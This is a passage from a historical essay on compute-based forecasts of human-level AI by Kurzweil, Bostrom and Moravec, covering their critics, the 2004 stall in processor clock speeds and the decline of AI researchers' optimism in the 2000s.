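Kurzweil gave 2023 as the result of the formula and "around 2020" elsewhere in the essay. The curve's bend brings the date forward by only four years compared with a straight line at the pace of 2000. Starting from a doubling time close to one year matters much more. The bend also reduces the effect of an error in the brain estimate. If matching the brain took a thousand times more computing power, the date would be eight or nine years later on the curve and 12 years later on the straight line.

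Kurzweil's forecast makes another favorable assumption. From 2000 on, it counts the simple operations of artificial neural networks, which he expected to cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary calculations. He estimated that this brings the date forward by about six years, so counting ordinary calculations instead would move it to the late 2020s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he halved his brain estimate to 10¹⁶, but this moves the date by only about a year.

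### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expected AI to arrive after the hardware needed to run it. He set out the sequence most clearly in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would have the capacity to emulate a brain by 2020, that the software would take until about 2030, and that the "Singularity" would follow in perhaps 2040 or 2050. In that reply, he defined the Singularity as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates the biological kind.

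He later settled on 2029 and 2045. In *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he calls 2029 "the consistent date" he has given for an AI to pass a valid Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records that he also bet on this prediction. Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, lists intermediate steps: $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, computers would be able to simulate an entire brain in 2025, and machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence in 2030.

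In a question-and-answer text about *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 was that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts found it unclear why a disruptive event should happen at that multiple, when Kurzweil's own predictions for the early 2030s already seemed disruptive enough. The criticism is fair, because the threshold is an amount of hardware and nothing in particular has to happen when the world reaches it. Using his estimates of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a brain and ten billion people, it is 10³⁵ calculations per second. His 2029 forecast, about the Turing test, can be checked by observation if people agree on the test's rules.

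### Bostrom's range

Bostrom asked when superintelligence might arrive. He defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He treated human-level AI as the main hurdle, because such machines would help build better ones. His lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ operations per second, was Moravec's. For the upper estimate, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result down to 10¹⁷.

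A computer performing 10¹⁷ operations per second could simulate each neuron separately, while 10¹⁴ is enough only with Moravec's more efficient method of imitating whole groups of neurons. Bostrom pointed out a problem with the lower figure. If people must build a complete brain before they can work out such shortcuts, the shortcuts will become available only after human-level AI exists.

He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. It needed six doublings to reach the lower estimate and 16 to reach the upper one. With doubling times of 12 and 18 months, he arrived at these dates, which are up to two years later than the bare arithmetic gives:

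| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower estimate | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Supercomputer | 2010 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2020–2023 |

Bostrom trusted the trend less than Kurzweil did. He thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, or past 2012. After that, forecasters would have to ask what was physically possible, and they could not work out from physics when it would happen. Only the dates for his lower estimate fall within that limit. He still thought the hardware would probably exist by 2025.

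Bostrom's original paper gives no probability for superintelligence. He wrote that he was outlining "the case for believing" that it would arrive in the first third of the 21st century, which many readers could take as a prediction.

### Ten years of postscripts

Bostrom added four dated postscripts to the paper in which, unusually for a forecaster, he checked his own forecast. In October 1998, he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered an $85 million machine that would perform 10 trillion operations per second. The original paper had mentioned a $94 million order for a machine that would perform 3 trillion operations per second. Hardware progress was on schedule or slightly ahead.

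By August 2000, progress seemed "somewhat faster than expected". IBM was planning Blue Gene, a supercomputer that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2005. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom later assumed a more cautious doubling time of two years and still expected supercomputers to reach the upper estimate of the brain's computing power before 2019. That date is consistent with starting at 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2005, since a hundredfold increase at that rate takes about 13 years.

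In his October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate. The machine ran at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a quarter of the speed planned earlier for that year. Even so, the record speed had doubled about every 13 months since December 1997, close to the faster of the two rates he had assumed.

The same postscript reported conflicting new evidence about the brain. A working model of early auditory processing supported Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴. But the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in detail, implied about 2 × 10¹⁹ for a whole brain, more than a hundred times Bostrom's upper estimate. Bostrom regarded this as a possible upper bound, since a simulation may include biological detail that intelligence does not need. At the doubling times he used in 1998, supercomputers would reach that figure between 2022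 and 2030.

Bostrom first gave a probability for superintelligence by 2033 in March 2008, putting it at less than 50%. He presented this as a clarification of the word "case" and did not say that his opinion had changed. He also left the paper's hardware dates unchanged. Hardware had met the earlier date by then, and he reported no major breakthrough in general AI.

### Scanning the brain or learning from experience

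Both forecasters expected programmers to use the brain as a model, but they differed on what to take from it. Kurzweil was interested in its design, which he described as hundreds of regions, each with its own types of neurons and patterns of connection. He expected researchers to have detailed models of all these regions within thirty years. His main example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Watts's software could pick out one speaker against background noise, which speech recognition programs had not been able to do before.

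The data would come from scanning brains. Kurzweil noted that researchers could already slice a frozen brain and examine it layer by layer, though not yet fast or finely enough, and that scanners for living brains were improving. He thought the most practical way to capture every important detail would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. But he expected those robots only by 2030, too late for software due in 2029, so his forecast relied on cruder scans being good enough.

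Bostrom wanted to copy the brain's methods of learning. A machine with cameras and microphones could then learn as a child does, partly through conversation. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and cited evidence that the cortex is a flexible, general-purpose mechanism. In newborn ferrets, the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features after surgeons redirected signals from the eyes to it. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If experience shapes most of the cortex, researchers need to discover much less about its inborn structure.

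Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. He had reservations about backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time rose dramatically as networks grew. Developers have since used backpropagation to train vastly larger networks, so this obstacle was smaller than he thought.

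Kurzweil and Bostrom differed in emphasis. Kurzweil also expected machines to learn, and predicted that by the 2010s computers would read and understand documents on their own, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. Bostrom thought some hand-coding of the brain's initial structure might be necessary. But if the regional details of the brain turn out not to matter, Kurzweil's scanning program involves a lot of unnecessary work, while Bostrom's approach is barely affected.

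### Objections to the hardware date

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking data points that fit the curves he wanted to find. He wrote that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

Kurzweil answered that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculator of 1901 offered better value than a computer of 2001. That answer shows that computing had improved, which Lanier had not denied, but not that the rate of improvement was itself increasing. The economist Nordhaus measured the history independently in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He found that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion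 and 76 trillion since manual calculation, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A single break would look like an upward curve on a plot of the whole century, but it would give no reason to expect doubling times to keep shrinking. If they stop shrinking, Kurzweil's date moves from about 2024 to about 2028.

A longer doubling time would delay Kurzweil's forecast far more. Ilkka Tuomi compared the many versions of Moore's law with the evidence in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's work, wrote that the data tend to show a doubling time closer to three years, whichever version one uses. At that rate, Kurzweil's 23 doublings would take until 2069. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Kurzweil seems to define "exponential" loosely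 and cites his response to Tuomi as an example of the resulting confusion.

The criticism that Kurzweil chose his data selectively is stronger against another of his charts, which ran from early life and the Cambrian explosion, when the main animal body plans appeared, to modern technology. Computers can be compared by price and speed, but nobody has a rule for deciding which events in the history of life count as milestones, and people can list more events from recent times because they know more about them. Kurzweil's forecast date for hardware does not depend on this chart, which supports only his broader claim that acceleration is a law of evolution.

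Lanier also objected that exponential trends end. His example was dinosaurs, which kept growing in an evolutionary arms race but never became as big as the universe. Kurzweil replied that cheaper computing always helps its users, whereas greater size does not always help an animal. This is a good reason to expect continued demand, but it does not show that engineers can meet it. For that, Kurzweil relied on the sixth technology arriving in time.

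### Objections to the arrival of AI

Kurzweil thought observers broadly accepted his hardware forecast. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said it was "more controversial" whether the software would exist. One critic, Lanier, accepted in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, but he denied that the quality of software would improve with the hardware.

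Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier, indexing had taken about an hour. On a new laptop that was far faster in every respect, it had to run overnight. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Large programs also accumulate old code whose parts fit together badly. Lanier called these troubles "brittleness", meaning that software breaks before it bends.

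Kurzweil conceded that software improved more slowly than hardware, but maintained that it still improved exponentially. In 1985, a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, recognized continuous speech and needed five minutes of training instead of three hours. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. At that rate, it would rise only about 30-fold by 2030. He did not claim that this would be enough, and relied on copying the brain's methods for the rest.

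Kurzweil's better reply was that neural networks and similar methods organize themselves, so a system can become more complex without programmers writing more brittle code. Lanier had exempted speech recognition and translation from his complaint, and programs in both fields learned from examples. Lanier had a partial answer: in every system he knew, a layer that could change quickly could not change much. A neural network running on a conventional operating system would therefore not suddenly rewrite the operating system. This argument is stronger against machines that redesign themselves overnight than against machines that learn to do more as people train them with more computing power.

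The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos put the objection more briefly, writing that chips do not necessarily get smarter as they get faster. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter, and described recent conversations with a German speaker through a program that translated speech in both directions. The example shows progress in one skill, but not whether many such skills add up to general intelligence.

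In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published a more systematic version, "The Singularity Isn't Near", in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that to get the software for human-level AI, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. In their view, understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, because researchers had only begun to learn how it works.

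Allen and Greaves expected science to slow down instead, because of what they called the "complexity brake". As researchers look more closely at a natural system, they usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to explain it. Each advance in neuroscience would then reveal more work, which faster computers would not remove.

In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. His main counterargument was that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. Moravec had made a similar argument from the size of the genome, and Kurzweil had already used the argument in a reply to Lanier. There he estimated that the genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information once repetitions are removed, which is less than Microsoft Word.

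The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's starting design has to be, but finding that description could still take a very long time. The genome specifies how the brain grows without explaining how the resulting brain thinks, and even a short program can be very hard to understand from its output. The complexity brake therefore remains a serious objection to Kurzweil's plan of modeling hundreds of brain regions.

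This objection is weaker against Bostrom's approach and weakest against building an intelligent system from scratch. Allen and Greaves doubted that route because AI programs had always been narrow and brittle. But they were describing the programs that existed in 2011, and developers could overcome such brittleness by training larger networks even if neuroscientists never fully explained the brain.

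## The halt in processor clock speeds after 2004

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom had all expected computing power to double every 12 to 18 months, and much of the chip industry agreed. In February 2002, *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002) reported that chip speeds were doubling more often than every 18 months. Intel, the dominant maker of microprocessors, had run part of a processor at 10 gigahertz (10 billion cycles a second) in its laboratory, while its fastest chip on sale ran at 2.2 gigahertz. Before the end of 2004, Intel had abandoned its plan to sell a 4-gigahertz chip.

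### Power, voltage and leakage

A processor is made of transistors, tiny switches that use energy and give off heat each time they turn on or off. The power that goes into switching follows a simple rule:

**power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency**

Capacitance is the amount of charge a transistor and its wires store per volt, and frequency is the clock speed. Because the voltage is squared, small changes in it have a large effect on power. In an example from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer design, lowering both voltage and frequency by 15% cuts power by 39%.

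In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, showed that manufacturers could shrink transistors and lower their voltage in the same proportion without increasing the heat from each area of a chip. If every dimension and the voltage fall by a factor of 1.4, capacitance also falls by 1.4, the square of the voltage halves, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the total heat stays the same. Under this rule, called Dennard scaling, each generation of chips could have twice as many transistors and a faster clock without needing better cooling.

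The rule failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold. To keep a chip fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers must lower the threshold too. But some current leaks through even when a transistor is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The leakage depends on the thermal energy of electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor.

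*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that from the mid-1990s, supply voltage fell in proportion to the size of a chip's smallest features, from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometers to about 1.3 volts at 0.13 micrometers. After that, voltage fell much more slowly. Chips with 0.065-micrometer features would have run at 0.65 volts if the proportion had held, but they needed just under 1 volt.

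Current also leaked through the insulating layer inside each transistor. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) states that this leakage becomes significant when the layer is thinner than about seven atoms. In 2007 manufacturers adopted new insulating materials, such as hafnium oxide, which let transistors keep shrinking but did not solve the threshold problem.

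At constant voltage, a smaller transistor that switches 1.4 times as often uses as much power as the larger one it replaces. Each generation fits twice as many transistors in the same area, so the heat from that area doubles. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, calculated a fourfold rise over two generations. Air cooling could not keep up with that for long. The first 32-bit microprocessors used about 2 watts, and a recent server chip that uses 270 watts is near the limit for air cooling.

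Chip designers had also used up their safety margin on power. According to Horowitz and colleagues, power per unit of area had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, largely because designers doubled clock speeds in each generation while the transistors themselves sped up by much less. They did this partly by splitting each instruction into shorter steps. Such gains are limited, so some of the growth that Moravec measured in the 1990s could not have continued even if voltages had kept falling.

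### Intel abandons the 4-gigahertz chip

In May 2004 Intel canceled Tejas, its planned successor to the then-current Pentium 4, along with a related server chip called Jayhawk. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on "dual core"* (2004) reported that the company would instead work on chips with two processors, or cores. An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that the cancellation had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties. But in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, Intel's president, Paul Otellini, said that without the change Intel would have "run into a power wall", and that it could not ship desktop processors at 150 watts.

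Later events support Otellini's version. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) reported in October that Intel had also dropped a 4-gigahertz Pentium due by the end of the year. Intel's fastest chip at the time ran at 3.6 gigahertz. IBM's engineers had reached the same conclusion about the physics. Bernard Meyerson, chief technologist of IBM's systems group, said "Classical scaling is dead" in the New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004).

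Many programmers learned what this meant for them from *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004), which *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed in March 2005. For decades, programs had run faster on each new computer without anyone rewriting them. Intel's processors had reached 2 gigahertz in August 2001, and Sutter calculated that the earlier trend would have produced 10 gigahertz by early 2005. He dated the break in the trend to the beginning of 2003.

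Sutter warned that two 3-gigahertz cores do not add up to one 6-gigahertz processor. The cores lose time coordinating with each other, and a program written as a single sequence of steps, as most were in 2004, can use only one of them. Amdahl's law limits even programs that divide their work among many cores. If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast.

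But Sutter thought Moore's law still held. Transistor counts continued to climb, and he expected chips' total throughput to keep rising for some years.

### What slowed and what continued

Hennessy and Patterson's textbook tracks the fastest processors on a standard set of test programs. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
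| Before 1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8.0 years |

Even the later figures may overstate single-processor performance, because since 2007 the fastest results have come from software that automatically spreads some of the work over several cores.

By the textbook's estimate, better chip manufacturing alone would have made processors about 35% faster each year before 2003. Better processor design supplied the rest of the 52% annual growth, and by 2003 processors were 7.5 times as fast as manufacturing improvements alone would have made them. Growth of 35% a year means doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI later measured a similar doubling time, 2.46 years, for graphics processors, though that figure is for performance per dollar rather than speed. A forecaster in 1998 who had separated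 the two sources of growth would have had a reason to expect a slower pace.

Transistor counts kept rising, but more slowly than before. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook compares an Intel chip of 2010, which had 1.17 billion transistors, with Apple's M2 of 2022, which had 20 billion. At the pace of Moore's law, the 2022 chip would have had about 106 billion. The M2 is a laptop chip, so the comparison overstates the shortfall for the largest chips. The increase was still 17-fold in 12 years, or a doubling about every three years.

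Manufacturers used many of the additional transistors to put more processors on each chip. This also saved power, because two processors running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. Dennard and colleagues projected that two more generations of shrinking would fit four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32% faster, so the chip would do 5.3 times as much work with no increase in total power. If a generation takes two years, that is growth of about 52% a year, the same rate at which single processors had improved before 2003. The projection assumed that engineers would solve several manufacturing problems and that programs could keep every processor busy.

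Price-performance also kept improving. Epoch AI gives doubling times of 2.46 years for 2006 to 2021 and 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025. Both are longer than the 12 months Moravec gave for the late 1990s, but much shorter than the eight-year doubling time for single processors.

The textbook also compares an $800 phone with the world's fastest computer of 2000, which cost more than $100 million and performed no better. The price of that performance fell at least 125,000-fold in about 25 years, halving roughly every 18 months. But supercomputers have always cost more per operation than mass-produced chips, partly because their processors need fast connections to one another, so the comparison exaggerates the trend.

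Writers disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, uses estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies to argue that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen back to about its 2005 level. Hennessy (2020), in slides for a talk, described the decline as slowing but did not say it had ended. If Constantin is right, chips can deliver more computation per dollar only by getting more operations out of each transistor.

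They have done this partly through specialization. A chip designed for one kind of calculation can devote more of its transistors to that calculation than a general-purpose processor can. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook calls specialization the only remaining way to improve speed, energy use and cost significantly. But this gain comes from design, as did the one that ended in 2003, and it may run out too, though Epoch AI's figure for 2023 to 2025 shows no sign of that.

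Price-performance figures based on peak speed also leave out the time a processor spends waiting for data. According to Constantin, peak chip speeds rose 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which main memory could supply data rose only 30-fold. The 90,000-fold figure is much higher than the roughly thousandfold rise implied by her estimate that graphics processors double in speed about every two years, probably because newer AI chips do much of their arithmetic with less precise numbers. Memory lagged far behind by either measure, and the best-run training jobs of the time used only about 60% of their chips' peak speed.

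### Fifty years at 60% a year

The makers of chips and computers had been as confident as the AI forecasters. In the mid-1990s a trade article, *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, referred to a "60%-per-year rule of thumb" for processors. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, computer scientists at Microsoft, calculated that computers would be 10 billion times more powerful by 2047 if growth continued at 60% a year. They considered an increase of at least 100,000-fold a safe estimate, which would require a doubling only every three years.

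Growth in the speed of ordinary microprocessors fell far short of 60% a year. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook lists a peak speed of 600 MIPS for a leading Intel chip of 1997 and 89,600 MIPS for one of 2021, an increase of about 150-fold. At 60% a year, the increase would have been almost 80,000-fold. Most of the shortfall came late. Bell and Gray cited an industry roadmap's prediction of 15,000 MIPS for 2010, and an Intel chip of that year reached a peak of 50,000, but only by combining four cores with a peak of about 12,500 each.

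Graphics processors have improved faster than Bell and Gray's safe figure requires. If their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for half a century, it would improve 1.3 million-fold, which is 13 times the safe figure but less than a thousandth of the 10 billion.

Bell and Gray also quoted an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure, and wrote that computers could match it by 2047. Starting from a 600-MIPS chip in 1997, that takes 20.7 doublings. At 60% growth a year, computers would get there around 2027, about 20 years early. At the slower rate of one doubling every 2.46 years, they would get there around 2048, only about a year late, even though the growth rate Bell and Gray used for their headline figure was far too high.

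### How many years the slowdown adds

Moravec's forecast of 1998, with its gap of 17.6 doublings, had less slack. A slowdown in 2004 affects only the doublings that remain at that point:

**delay = doublings remaining × (new doubling time − old doubling time)**

If computing power doubled every year from 1998, six doublings were complete by 2004 and 11.6 remained. With a new doubling time of 2.46 years, each remaining doubling takes 1.46 years longer, for a total delay of 17 years. If it doubled every 18 months instead, 13.6 doublings remained in 2004. Each takes 0.96 years longer, for a total delay of 13 years.

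Epoch AI's newer figure shortens the delay. The table shows when the gap would close under different assumptions about growth after 2004:

| Doubling time after 2004 | If power doubled every 12 months until 2004 | If power doubled every 18 months until 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2016 | 2024 |
| 2.46 years until 2021, then 1.7 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 2.46 years throughout | 2033 | 2037 |
| 4.4 years, the slowest earlier estimate | 2055 | 2064 |

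The middle two rows show delays of 8 to 17 years. In the 18-month column, which fits Moravec's own date best, the slowdown moves his forecast from the 2020s into the 2030s. These dates come from growth rates alone and leave out any one-time gain from switching to a different kind of chip.

The slowdown's effect on other forecasts depends on how much more computing growth they required. Kurzweil's forecast required 23 doublings from 2000, with an initial doubling time of 14 months. Lengthening the doubling time to 2.46 years in 2004 would delay his hardware date by about 25 years even without the acceleration he expected, and the slowdown is direct evidence against that acceleration. Bostrom's lower estimate for supercomputers was unaffected, because IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005.

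For a forecaster who measured progress by the speed of a single processor, the slowdown delayed the closing of Moravec's gap by some 80 years. The gap would have closed around 2027 if speed had kept growing at 52% a year, but it closes around 2108 at the textbook's slower rates for the years after 2003.

### Programs that could use many processors

The halt in clock speeds would be a reason to abandon compute-based forecasts mainly if AI needed one fast processor and could not use many slower ones. Moravec's estimate was a total for the whole brain, in which billions of neurons operate at the same time and each fires at most about a thousand times a second, so matching it does not require a fast clock. Artificial neural networks can also use many slower processors, because most of their work consists of multiplications that can be done at the same time. Developers later ran them on graphics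 processors for that reason.

In 2004, people had less reason to expect that AI would make use of the additional processors. Most programs followed a single sequence of steps, and ACM Queue noted that mainstream software development had been able to ignore parallel computing for 30 years. Moravec's own trial of a parallel computer in 1992 had been disappointing. Anyone who expected AI to come from conventional programs of logical rules had good reason to think that most of the additional processors would sit idle.

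But the stall in clock speeds did not settle that argument, which was about software. It did show that the growth rates of the 1990s were a poor guide to the next 20 years. A forecaster who accounted for this would have added roughly a decade to Moravec's date, dropped Kurzweil's assumption of accelerating growth, and asked which AI methods could run in parallel. Abandoning the forecasts altogether made sense only for someone who believed that no AI method could run in parallel.

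## How AI research and opinion turned away in the 2000s

When clock speeds stalled in 2004, most AI researchers already doubted that anyone would soon build a human-level machine, and few had ever accepted forecasts based on computing power. Interest in such machines was growing outside the field, so these forecasts lost attention only among some audiences.

### Who turned away

Two polls, 34 years apart, suggest how far researchers' expectations fell. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, and another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). In July 2006, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the workshop that launched the field. In a poll there on when computers would "simulate every aspect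 of human intelligence", 41% of respondents chose more than 50 years and 41% chose never, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. At most 18% expected it within 50 years, compared with 59% in 1972.

The comparison is rough, partly because nobody knows how many people answered in 2006, and many were probably students. The phrase "every aspect" of intelligence may also have made respondents think of consciousness, a harder standard than adult ability. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of researchers about machines that could do most human jobs, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance that such machines would exist by 2040. So the wording probably accounts for some of the pessimism at Dartmouth. The polls also don't show when opinion changed, because Muehlhauser knew of no survey on the question between 1972 and 2005. The histories he read place most of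 the change in the 1970s.

In June 2008, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large engineering society, devoted an issue to the singularity. In the opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, executive editor Glenn Zorpette wrote that the emperor "isn't wearing anything". The magazine also printed short statements from ten well-known figures. Five rejected the idea or thought it was far off. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries, Gordon Moore called himself a skeptic, and the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that processing power "is not a pixie dust". Three were sympathetic, including Gordon Bell, who with Jim Gray had forecast 50 years of growth in computing. The other two did not say whether it would happen.

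Readers disagreed about the issue's slant. In *What we talk about when we talk about singularity*, Nicholas Carr found both enthusiasm and skepticism, sometimes in the same article. In the Slashdot summary *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, jbcarr83 (2008) thought most of the articles supported the view that the singularity will happen. Both readings have some basis, because several contributors expected intelligent or conscious machines eventually and objected only to the timetable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, was sure that people would build a general intelligence but strongly suspected that it would not happen before 2030. Compute-based forecasts are meant to predict the date, so they fared worse in the issue than the idea of human-level AI did.

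Moravec also dropped out of the debate. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, describes him as "publicly silent for almost 2 decades" and says that until recently hardly anyone believed his forecasts. His silence is weak evidence about the method, since he had other work at Seegrid, which he co-founded in 2003 to make self-guided factory vehicles. But his silence left Kurzweil as the method's main public advocate.

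### Who started listening

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Three years later, Zorpette complained about best-selling books, an annual conference and a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press". In October 2008, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, gave a talk called "Countdown to Singularity" at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, four years after Intel gave up on its 4-gigahertz chip. An attendee's report, *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), predicted that soon nobody would be able to dismiss the concept as irrelevant. The next summit, in New York, drew more than 800 people and charged $498 for a weekend ticket, according to Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*.

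Compute-based forecasts probably reached more people in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the new audience was futurists, entrepreneurs and readers of popular technology books. Among AI researchers, the method had less support even before the 2000s. Moravec acknowledged in 1998, when chip speeds were doubling every year, that many experienced researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries.

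Counting predictions by decade in the largest collection of published AI forecasts is an unreliable way to tell whether attention fell. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled the collection for the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, and its contents depend as much on where they looked as on what people wrote. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its forecasts by individuals. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one blogger, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19, although Muehlhauser's text gives 29. The increase in forecasts around 2011 reflects Kruel's interviews more than any revival of interest.

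Muehlhauser found that the collection holds only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three came from extending the growth of computing power until it matched the brain. Once AI researchers had stopped publishing dates, almost all the remaining forecasts were calculated from hardware. The method remained a minority practice for decades. It became popular in the 2000s, but it still did not persuade most AI researchers.

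### A field that had learned caution

Researchers were also cautious because their predecessors had made bold promises and then lost funding. In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1973, the American defense research agency was spending less on AI, and a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how severe the downturn was, and Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, described 1975 to 1985 as boom years. But they agree that researchers had learned to avoid giving optimistic dates.

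The AI boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One, R1, configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was about useful, narrow products and hardly at all about human-level AI. Senior researchers were still nervous. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI Winter" if expectations rose too high. A few years later, companies found the systems expensive to maintain, the market collapsed, and the name stuck.

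After this second disappointment, some researchers stopped using the term "artificial intelligence". John Markoff reported in the New York Times in 2005 that, at the field's low point, computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like dreamers. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's later ran an article headed "AI: It's OK Again", implying that its readers remembered a time when AI was out of favor. In Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), a contributor quotes Peter Norvig of Google as saying that people had gone from lamenting that AI was a failure to lamenting that it was a success.

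Most successful AI work in the 2000s was narrow, and researchers with deadlines and customers had little use for a forecast of human-level AI in the 2020s. *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006), a newspaper report on the Dartmouth anniversary, describes software that turns speech into text but cannot discuss it, and cameras that steady a picture but cannot tell what it shows. One company's product judged whether newspaper articles were favorable to its clients. The company's vice president said that simple technology could solve many of people's problems, and saw no need for human-level intelligence.

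Research methods were also shifting toward learning from data. Eugene Charniak told the Dartmouth conference that statistics had taken over language processing "because it works". Translation programs learned from large collections of text, and one translated between Arabic and English although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. Neural networks also learn from data, but they did not yet benefit much from this shift. Researchers had largely abandoned them once before, after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits. In the early 2000s, many researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the boundary with the widest margin and have firmer mathematical guarantees. These worked well on the modest collections of data then available. But the time needed to train the usual kind grows at least with the square of the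 number of examples, so they were poorly suited to turning much more data and computing power into better results.

### Why a thousandfold increase seemed to buy so little

By Moravec's figures, the computing power available to a typical AI program had risen from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 500 in 1998, and would have passed 1,000 soon afterwards. Computers in general had improved a thousandfold since the early 1980s. Yet at the Dartmouth anniversary nobody could point to a machine that understood a conversation. Anyone who had expected intelligence to grow in proportion to computing power had good reason to be disappointed.

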